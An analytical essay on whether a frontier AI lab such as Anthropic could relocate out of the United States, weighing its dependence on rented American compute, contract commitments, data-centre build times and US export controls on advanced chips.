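# Could a Frontier AI Lab Move Out of Its Home Country?

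## What would it mean for an AI lab to leave its country?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The leading ones are mostly American: Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Their nearest competitors are Chinese. A lab's home state is the country where it is based and whose government has the most power over it. That government can regulate the lab, tax it, refuse to buy from it, restrict its exports and, at the extreme, take it over. The idea behind relocation is that a lab could escape some of that power by moving to another country.

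Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI policy, found no previous discussion of the possibility when he wrote an early forum note that he labelled a brainstorm. He asked whether important AI development might end up happening outside the countries that looked likely to lead, and he doubted that it would. If it did, he thought the cause was more likely to be a strong company leaving the United States than a third country's own programme catching up. He thought the location would matter a good deal, because the state where powerful AI appears sets the rules for it and can probably nationalise the project. His impression was that large American companies mostly could leave and large Chinese ones could not, but he said he knew too little law to be confident.

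The case of Manus, an AI company whose sale to Meta was reversed even after it had moved to Singapore, has since given some support to the Chinese half of that guess. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, directly contradicts the American half. It argues that the president could easily stop such a departure and probably would.

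### What a lab consists of

The models these companies build are very large sets of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly as the system works through text, code and other data, until its outputs become useful. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files that people can copy like any others, and anyone who has them and enough machines can run the model. The machines are the harder part, because training and running frontier models takes computing power, or compute, from very large numbers of specialised chips working together in data centres.

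Labs rent most of these machines. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft builds the data centre, fills it with chips and rents them out over the network. The customer decides what software runs, but the cloud company controls the building and the power supply and can close the account. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows in unusual detail how much it depends on such companies. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven infrastructure contracts in it worth $630 billion, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay about 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, which is very little for a business that depends on hardware.

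Other reports on the filing give different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) has the lower figure, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. By any of these counts, the company has promised its suppliers far more than it holds in cash, and a lab that left the country would still owe much of what it had promised. Tully reports that Anthropic is also starting to buy some chips itself and to equip data centres that other firms operate. Owning chips would matter in a move because the lab would have hardware to ship, rather than only contracted access to someone else's.

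In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written in March 2026, Leicht calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". He strongly rejects the common picture of a lab as a software firm whose engineers might be tempted away by a nicer city. His description may understate the engineers' importance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and some of what such people know isn't written down: which experiments failed, how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, which results to distrust. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard treats this tacit knowledge as central to how far a state can coerce a lab. It also matters for relocation, because a lab that took its weights and code but lost half its researchers would keep its existing model but might not be able to build the next one.

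A contested move abroad could also drive away customers, though it is unclear how many. By Tully's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, and has 11,900 business customers that each spend over $100,000 a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's cloud commitments are fixed.

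Investors are the other source of money. Leicht argued in March that Anthropic would not give up its planned share sale by relocating, because it would have to start again with investors and list on a smaller stock exchange. Anthropic has since completed the sale, listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 with an offering worth about $81 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. The argument about timing therefore no longer applies, but the lab now has another tie to its home country because its shareholders include several of its suppliers, most of them American.

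The last part of a lab to consider is its legal identity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation with its offices in San Francisco. A public benefit corporation has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors, and a company that the founders own holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If Anthropic ever wanted to become a foreign company, a small number of people could probably approve the change on its behalf.

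### Four things that people call leaving

The mildest form of leaving is opening offices abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI are both doing this, and Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reported that US labs were taking record amounts of office space in London. An office abroad lets a lab hire people who don't want to live in California or can't get a visa to live there. The company, its weights and its main computing capacity stay where they were, under the same law.

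Placing data centres abroad goes further. If the lab runs its models there, copies of the weights will usually be stored there too, and the host country gains leverage over the lab because it can switch the site off. Leicht thinks allied democracies should want this leverage. He proposes that a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business should sit in friendly countries, while the developers remain American and Washington keeps a say in what technology moves. Foreign offices and foreign data centres are both forms of partial relocation, because the home state has less control over some of the assets but keeps firm control over the company.

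A lab can also change its headquarters or place of incorporation without moving any chips. That alters which country's company law applies to it, and perhaps where it pays tax and where its directors meet.

Full exit means moving enough computing power, weights, staff, money and legal identity that the home state loses its leverage over the lab. Redwood Research lists chips, employees, money and intellectual property as what a company would have to take, and adds that if the company still relied on American cloud providers, the government would have a way to enforce its restrictions. A lab could therefore keep a sales office in San Francisco and still have made a full exit, as long as losing the office would not seriously harm it.

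An example from Leicht's essay shows why reincorporating abroad achieves little by itself. Suppose Anthropic became a European company but kept a subsidiary in the United States, which went on renting computing power from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Its models would still run on machines in the United States, owned by an American company that has to obey American orders. Without needing any authority over the European parent, the government could restrict what Amazon may provide to the subsidiary, and the lab would lose the means to train its next model and to serve many of its customers. Reincorporation might even leave the lab worse off, since Leicht thinks the administration already has the tools to control a foreign firm's access to US-based compute.

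### Why a lab might want to go

The first motive Stein-Perlman listed was avoiding seizure. He reasoned that a state can largely expropriate property inside its own territory unless it has contracted not to. He suggested that the company first get another state to legally protect it against expropriation, then move its hardware there, and possibly its headquarters and workers too. The order matters because moving puts the lab within reach of the new state's power to expropriate, and only the legal protection makes its position different from the one it left.

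Americans now openly discuss government ownership of AI companies. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump was receptive to partial government ownership, an idea he shares with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. By October, Ackerman (2026) was calling for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. A forced merger, in which the state combines rival labs into one national project, would also end a company's independence, even if its shareholders got a fair price. None of this is close to becoming law. Redwood Research notes that a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but Redwood Research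 notes that the parts that might have allowed a seizure have expired.

Unwanted regulation is a weaker reason to move than it seems, though much depends on what the rules restrict. A rule about which AI products a company may sell to Americans would bind a lab in Toronto as firmly as one in San Francisco, and a lab that stayed in San Francisco could still sell the restricted product abroad. Stein-Perlman thought the incentive to relocate would grow only if the United States restricted the development of AI systems as well as their deployment, which he considered unlikely. Restrictions on development are more likely now. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reported in September that talk of existential risk had entered the mainstream and strengthened calls for regulation, though Trump was resisting any slowdown. Redwood Research also lists restrictive federal rules, including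 those meant to prevent catastrophes, among the things that could make a lab want to leave.

The third motive, retaliation, has the best recent evidence. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software anyway, if it did not accept their terms by that Friday. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the product is too dangerous to buy, while the second implies that the government needs it. A lab weighing its position therefore has to consider that its government could punish it and compel its cooperation at the same time.

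Anthropic still treats the danger as real. Its prospectus told investors that its statements on AI policy could lead government bodies to target it selectively through investigations, enforcement and licensing restrictions. The prospectus also listed immigration or visa action against the company's personnel, which Rahman (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but few American companies have had reason to include this one.

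### From forum note to public debate

Two US government actions against Anthropic in 2026 made relocation a public question. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a June export directive barred foreign nationals from two of its newest models. Within days of the Pentagon's announcement, Leicht argued against Europeans who imagined that the company might simply move to Europe, and asked them not to propose it in open letters. He thought a public offer would give Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knew the company could not leave. He also thought an offer would force Anthropic to refuse loudly in order to look loyal.

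After the June directive, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. He was concerned about countries that depend on American models, which is a different problem from a lab that depends on America, but discussion of the two soon merged. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech* went further and urged AI firms to move. On 1 July, *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026) reported that Austrian politicians had written to the European Union about offering Anthropic a "new home". By then, the US government had lifted the June restrictions.

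It is unclear what the Austrians would have counted as a home, and this ambiguity is common in the debate. A research office in Vienna and a full exit would both qualify, though they are very different. Redwood Research considers a bleak version of a full exit, in which a company's people cut their losses and leave. Existing powers probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their private money. They would be largely out of their home country's reach, but without their chips, weights and American funding, they would lose their competitive position unless they had started extremely far ahead. By contrast, a lab that reincorporated in Europe but kept renting computing power from Amazon might stay at the frontier for as long as Washington allowed, but it would have gained no independence.

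A move must avoid both outcomes to achieve its purpose. The test is therefore whether the lab can leave, stay at the frontier and be free of its home state's leverage, all at once.

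## How much of a lab's computing power could be replaced abroad?

A lab that moved would need enough machines in its new country to keep pace with the rivals it left behind. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents, has the best public record of where such machines are. In late November 2026 its list covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

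The five largest sites are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
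| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column is calculated by simple division.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns any of these sites. Anthropic runs its models at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, and OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene site. The largest foreign site in Epoch AI's overview is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 megawatts.

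In September the list covered about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is unlikely to omit many very large foreign sites, because Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States than for those inside. The figures for individual sites are approximate. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

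The usual estimate is that the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that it had about that share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart the bank published in February, gives the same two figures and puts the European Union below 5 per cent, but it uses Epoch AI's data and so isn't a second measurement. Counting data centres is of little use here because it gives a small server building the same weight as Colossus 2. It also makes the American lead look even larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

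Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some of that compute is in other countries, but a lab that rented it would still be renting from an American company.

Data centres already under construction won't soon make much difference to how much computing power a lab could replace abroad. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that more than 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. That leaves roughly 6 gigawatts for all other countries, and the worldwide count includes data centres not meant for AI. Anthropic alone was heading for about 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to figures from the technology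 publication The Information cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### What Anthropic has signed for

Anthropic has grown to that size very quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Parekh gives 9.5 gigawatts for 2027 and over 15 for 2028.

Press reports on the October prospectus disagreed about the size of the contracts behind this growth because reporters were adding up different things. Anthropic had left the total blank, and the measures it did publish overlap, as *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out. An amendment of 2 November put purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings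 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half by the end of 2030.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276 billion with three American cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion with Google up to 2033, $110 billion with Amazon up to 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft up to 2033. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can't cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

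The arrangement with SpaceX gives much less security. Forlini reports a series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The first deals, from May, cover capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that either party could end those agreements on 90 days' notice. If the lab fell out with Washington, SpaceX could therefore end them without breach.

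Redwood Research found no good breakdown of each lab's compute by country, but it believes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The sites that Anthropic's suppliers and lenders have disclosed fit that belief. Google's chips for Anthropic's leased data centres are reportedly going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). In August Anthropic also agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years. Nscale is a London company, but the capacity is in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026).

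### Leicht's comparison, eight months on

When Leicht argued in March that Europe couldn't poach Anthropic, he compared their supplies of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the kind of arithmetic AI requires. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a 2.2-gigawatt campus, about 17 times the roughly 57,000 accelerators in all of EuroHPC, the European Union's network of public supercomputers.

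The campus Leicht refers to is New Carlisle, and his figure of 2.2 gigawatts is for the finished site. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,925 megawatts of IT power in 2028, or about 2.3 gigawatts including cooling. Leicht was therefore comparing a planned American site with the European machines that existed when he wrote. That is a little unfair to Europe, but his conclusion still holds, because the half of the campus now operating has the computing power of 818,000 H100s. If every EuroHPC accelerator were as fast as an H100, the entire European public system would have about 7 per cent of that.

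The chip count is the weaker part of the comparison because chips differ in speed. A Trainium2 is slower than an H100, which is slower than Nvidia's later chips, so a million of one chip may do less work than half a million of another. In the table, New Carlisle draws about a quarter more power than Abilene but has about a fifth less compute, because Amazon filled much of it with Trainium2 chips while Abilene has newer Nvidia ones. Counting in H100-equivalents only partly corrects for such differences, since it measures peak speed and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a great deal when thousands of chips train a single model. Location and availability matter too. The 57,000 accelerators spread across several countries, which European scientists already use for their own work, are much less useful to a lab than 57,000 in one building.

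A fairer test would also count privately owned machines in Europe. Stanford HAI reports that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. If the European Union has at most 5 per cent of that, its total is no more than about 850,000. That is roughly the capacity of the New Carlisle data centre, and Anthropic's whole fleet is several times larger. Other customers are already using the European chips.

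Leicht also noted that the EU's planned "gigafactories", large publicly backed AI data centres, would not operate before 2028. His main point, that an ally couldn't host a frontier lab with the machines it already has, therefore holds in December.

### One gigawatt abroad

Suppose a lab needs one gigawatt of IT power in another country. That would be a fifth of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026, enough for serious training work but far too little to replace all of it.

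At the newer sites in the table, a gigawatt powers about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips depends on their design. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Google's agreement with Anthropic covered up to a million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and more than a gigawatt of capacity, so one gigawatt would power somewhat under a million TPUs. Nvidia's recent chips are larger and use more power, so a gigawatt would power about half a million of them.

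Judging by Anthropic's recent borrowing, a gigawatt of computing power costs about $46 billion, including chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that lenders are providing roughly $35 billion for TPU systems that need a little over a gigawatt. It also reports that five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for such machines, or around $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The estimate is rough because loans may not cover a project's full cost and prices in another country could differ.

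A lab of Anthropic's size could afford that sum. According to Sean, the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. But replacing all 5 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, and the company's American suppliers would still expect their minimum payments.

Weight alone would not stop a lab from moving its chips abroad. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, a cabinet holding 72 chips, weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so half a million chips would fill about 7,000 racks and weigh around 10,000 tonnes. Networking and cooling equipment would add to that. A large cargo aircraft carries about 100 tonnes, so moving the racks would take about a hundred flights. An airline could do this in weeks, though it would be expensive and conspicuous.

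Building the site takes most of the time. The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI, and most of those are American projects with experienced builders. The builder has to secure land, permits and an electricity supply, put up the halls and install the cooling. A facility with one gigawatt for its chips needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total, well above San Diego's average consumption. If the local grid can't supply that much, the lab or its landlord has to build a power station as well. Some of Anthropic's planned American sites are to have their own gas-fired generators.

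A lab could wait for its chips while the data center was being built. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a lab could order chips about six months after breaking ground and still have them when the halls were ready. Installation is quick. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months between delivery and paid use in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

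Power and buildings therefore set the schedule. Global Data Center Hub reached the same view of Anthropic's domestic plans and identified power as the bottleneck. A lab in a hurry might look for a site that already has a large electricity connection, such as a bitcoin mine. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company called Volta whose first site is a hydro-powered Norwegian campus leased from a bitcoin miner. The scale is smaller, however. At the prices above, the $5 billion debt package would pay for about half a gigawatt of empty buildings, or a tenth of a gigawatt with chips included.

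A gigawatt would also matter less by the time the new site opened. If Anthropic keeps to its plans, it will have more than 15 gigawatts in 2028, and Epoch AI expects the largest single site by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to have 2.3. The lab's foreign gigawatt would be useful for research and for serving nearby customers, but it wouldn't be enough to keep up with a rival that had stayed in America.

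### Ship the chips, build anew or keep renting

A lab could try to move the chips it already uses to its foreign site. This mostly wouldn't work for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they generally don't own those chips. Amazon, for example, has no obvious reason to ship the chips in its New Carlisle data center overseas for Anthropic, particularly if the US government objects.

Anthropic plans to equip data centres that partners run, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, but this would not leave it free to move the chips abroad. It leases them, at a rent that Forlini estimates at $125.2 billion over five years. The lessor owns the chips, and lenders who have advanced tens of billions of dollars against a warehouse of TPUs in Texas would want a say before anyone moved them to another continent.

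Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, by contrast, own most of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about five million H100-equivalents. Google could physically ship a gigawatt's worth of chips. But its AI lab is one division of a very large American company, and much of its hardware serves search, advertising and cloud customers who would stay where they are.

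Even a lab that owned its chips would gain less from shipping them abroad than it might expect. Reusing them would save most of the $35 billion for hardware, but they need the same building and electricity as new chips, and those take the two years. The chips would also earn nothing while they were offline, so the lab would do better to keep them running where they are until the foreign building was ready. It would also need permission to ship them, because moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them.

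Building new data centers avoids the argument over who owns the old chips. It also lets the lab choose a host country, a landlord and a source of power with independence in mind. The difficulty is that the lab would have to keep training and serving customers on American machines during construction, while a government that wanted it to stay could watch the work. Even if the lab announced nothing, it couldn't hide a gigawatt data center, since Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images and permits, and an intelligence agency could do the same.

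If the lab lost access to its American machines early, it would have to buy whatever capacity it could find elsewhere at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this was one of two main reasons the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic could still buy from all the American suppliers at the time, which a lab cut off from American machines could not do.

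The fastest option by far is for the lab to move its headquarters abroad and keep renting American data centres, since it would lose no compute on the day it moves. But it would gain no freedom from the US government, which could still act against the company that owns the data centres. Leicht gives the example of a European Anthropic that still depended on Amazon. Renting from a foreign company such as Nscale doesn't necessarily help, because the US government can act against Nscale's machines in West Virginia as easily as Amazon's.

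The reverse arrangement, an American cloud company's data centre on foreign soil, gives a lab somewhat more protection. The host government could stop anyone from removing the machines, and might order the site to stay open. But the American owner would still control the accounts, the maintenance and the supply of new chips. A lab would need both a foreign site and a foreign operator to be free of its home state. Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest there are few large foreign operators, especially since some of the computing power that the big American companies don't own is Chinese.

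Anthropic has one technical advantage in looking for other suppliers. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that assigns work among them. Forlini reports that the software took years of investment. A lab that had written all its code for Amazon's Trainium chips would have to rewrite much of it if it lost Amazon, whereas Anthropic could keep using whichever of the other three companies' chips it could still get, though those companies are American too.

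### Does today's hardware matter at all?

Someone who thinks relocation is feasible could reply that a lab's current hardware is the wrong thing to count, because labs own few data centres and so have little to abandon. They could add that AI hardware ages so fast that whatever a lab uses today will hardly matter in two years, and that new hardware can be installed anywhere.

A lab planning to leave would have little reason to spend much effort on rescuing old chips. Anthropic's $482 million of capital spending in the first half of 2026 would buy about a hundredth of a gigawatt at the prices above. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and if that continues, today's entire stock will be about 9 per cent of the total in two years. OpenAI's compute has grown around fourfold a year, and at that rate its present machines would make up a sixteenth of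 its fleet after the same period. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, the current record holder would have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity by the end of 2028.

New hardware can go only where there is a finished building with enough electricity, and a lab has to choose those places years ahead, so the last step of the argument, that new hardware can go anywhere, is wrong. Anthropic commits to buildings first and picks the chips later, describing its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". By the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun and start between 2026 and 2028. Global Data Center Hub notes that its chip leases run for five years while some of its power and facility contracts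 run for twenty. A lab therefore installs successive generations of chips at the same site.

A lab that wanted to leave in 2026 would already have settled where most of its 2028 computing capacity will be. Judging by public plans, so would its rivals. The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects to be completed by 2028 are all in the United States: two for Microsoft and Meta, one for Anthropic, one for OpenAI, and Colossus 2.

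Renting compute doesn't make it much easier for a lab to move either. If its providers cut it off, the lab would have no hardware to sell to pay for replacements. It would also be short of compute from the start. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply, so it has no idle compute to use during a two-year gap, when the world's stock of compute might grow tenfold.

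The objection is strongest for capacity that a lab hasn't yet committed to. Anthropic expects to use a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute between 2028 and 2031, which it leaves out of its table of fixed obligations. Sean lists this compute as an addition to the Google contract, so it would do little to reduce the company's dependence on American suppliers, but some of it could perhaps be housed abroad. A lab that began choosing foreign sites now could have a substantial share of its computing power outside the United States by about 2030, if it could still get the chips.

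## Could the United States cut off chips to a lab that had left?

A lab that moved to London or Paris today could keep buying American-designed chips without a licence from the US government. In Singapore it would need a licence as soon as it stopped being American, and in Abu Dhabi it would need one whether or not it was still American. The rule that sets these requirements took effect on 19 November 2026. The government could change it within days, so it is a weak basis for planning a data centre that takes two years to build.

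### How the export rules reach a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on sending civilian and dual-use technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules apply to goods more than to companies, so anyone who moves an item "subject to the EAR" from one country to another must follow them, American or not. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

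US export controls list advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set up the current way of classifying chips, which relies on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip enters the most tightly controlled category at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower TPP if it has a lot of computing power for its size. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the chips a frontier lab would want for training are far above the threshold.

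The EAR also sort countries into groups. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. Exporting advanced chips to a country in any of these groups requires a licence. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4. Britain, France and Singapore are in none of the three, though BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a country by name.

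The United States can restrict exports to a particular recipient or for a particular purpose even where it doesn't restrict the destination. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that can receive some or all American technology only under licence. BIS can also send a single supplier an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a named item or customer now needs a licence. In August 2022 Nvidia received one about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, six weeks before BIS published a general rule.

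A lab could not avoid these controls by taking its own chips with it. Under the EAR, any shipment out of the United States is an export, even if nothing is sold. A lab that flew its servers from Texas to Singapore would be the exporter, and its Singapore office would be the recipient. Sending the servers on to Malaysia would be a reexport. Handing them to a different user inside Singapore would be an in-country transfer, and BIS can require a licence for that too.

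Buying chips directly from Asia would not help either. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to Europe without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls still cover an advanced chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. Chip factories everywhere depend on American machines, so the rule covers Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. It would also cover a chip that a British lab designed in Britain and ordered from TSMC.

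The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats BIS's choice to keep this provision's worldwide reach as a major development. A shipment of chips from Taiwan to a lab that had moved to London is subject to the EAR, even though it currently needs no licence. BIS could therefore restrict the lab by adding a licence requirement, without first extending its jurisdiction.

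### What changed in November 2026

The rule now in force, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns China, not American companies that move abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) announced that, unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A lab that had quarrelled with the White House therefore could not count on its case being left to BIS, a specialist bureau in the Commerce Department.

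The rule restores the licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, after a 2025 rule had replaced them on paper with a worldwide requirement. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on to others. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

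Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need the licence for those five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The first monthly reporting cycle starts on 1 December, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). An American lab quietly building a base in Singapore would therefore appear in its suppliers' monthly reports.

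The other large change concerns data centres that rent out their machines. Wherever the data centre is, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, less than a thousandth of a one-gigawatt site. Morrison Foerster point out that sites linked to share work count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

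BIS also applied the control to existing arrangements. A data centre that was serving such customers before publication has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Still, most data-centre companies need new chips every year or two, so few would want to challenge BIS.

A departed lab would break this rule only if it rented large amounts of computing power to, say, a Chinese company. The rule matters to the lab mainly as a precedent. BIS has shown that it can make a foreign data centre's supply of chips depend on where its customers have their headquarters, even after the chips are installed. If BIS wrote a similar control for a lab that had left, a Norwegian or British data centre operator would have to choose between keeping the lab as a customer and receiving more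 chips.

The rule also affects labs that design their own chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and related provisions, a factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of rebutting that presumption for designers in countries that face a chip licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter as well as the designer's own location. A lab in Singapore or Abu Dhabi would therefore have more trouble ordering its own chips from TSMC than a lab in London.

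### One lab, four cities

The location of a company's headquarters can determine whether it needs a US licence for advanced chips. Chinese companies have faced a licence requirement on this basis since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a company needs a licence anywhere outside the United States if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's London subsidiary therefore needs a licence for chips that a British firm in the same city can buy without one. An American headquarters or parent, by contrast, removes the licence requirement in the five newly listed countries.

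A lab that had moved its parent company to London, Paris, Abu Dhabi or Singapore would be in neither position, so whether it needed a licence would depend on where it put the chips. The table covers the case where it puts them in its new home city, and is based on BIS's summary of the rule and Morrison Foerster's reading of it.

| New home | Does it need a licence while the parent is American? | Does it need one once the parent is local? |
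|---|---|---|
| London | No | No |
| Paris | No | No |
| Abu Dhabi | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |

The change of parent makes no immediate difference in London or Paris, because neither Britain nor France is in the restricted groups, among the five added countries, or under an arms embargo. But if the Secretary added the lab's new home country to the list, the lab would no longer qualify for the American exemption.

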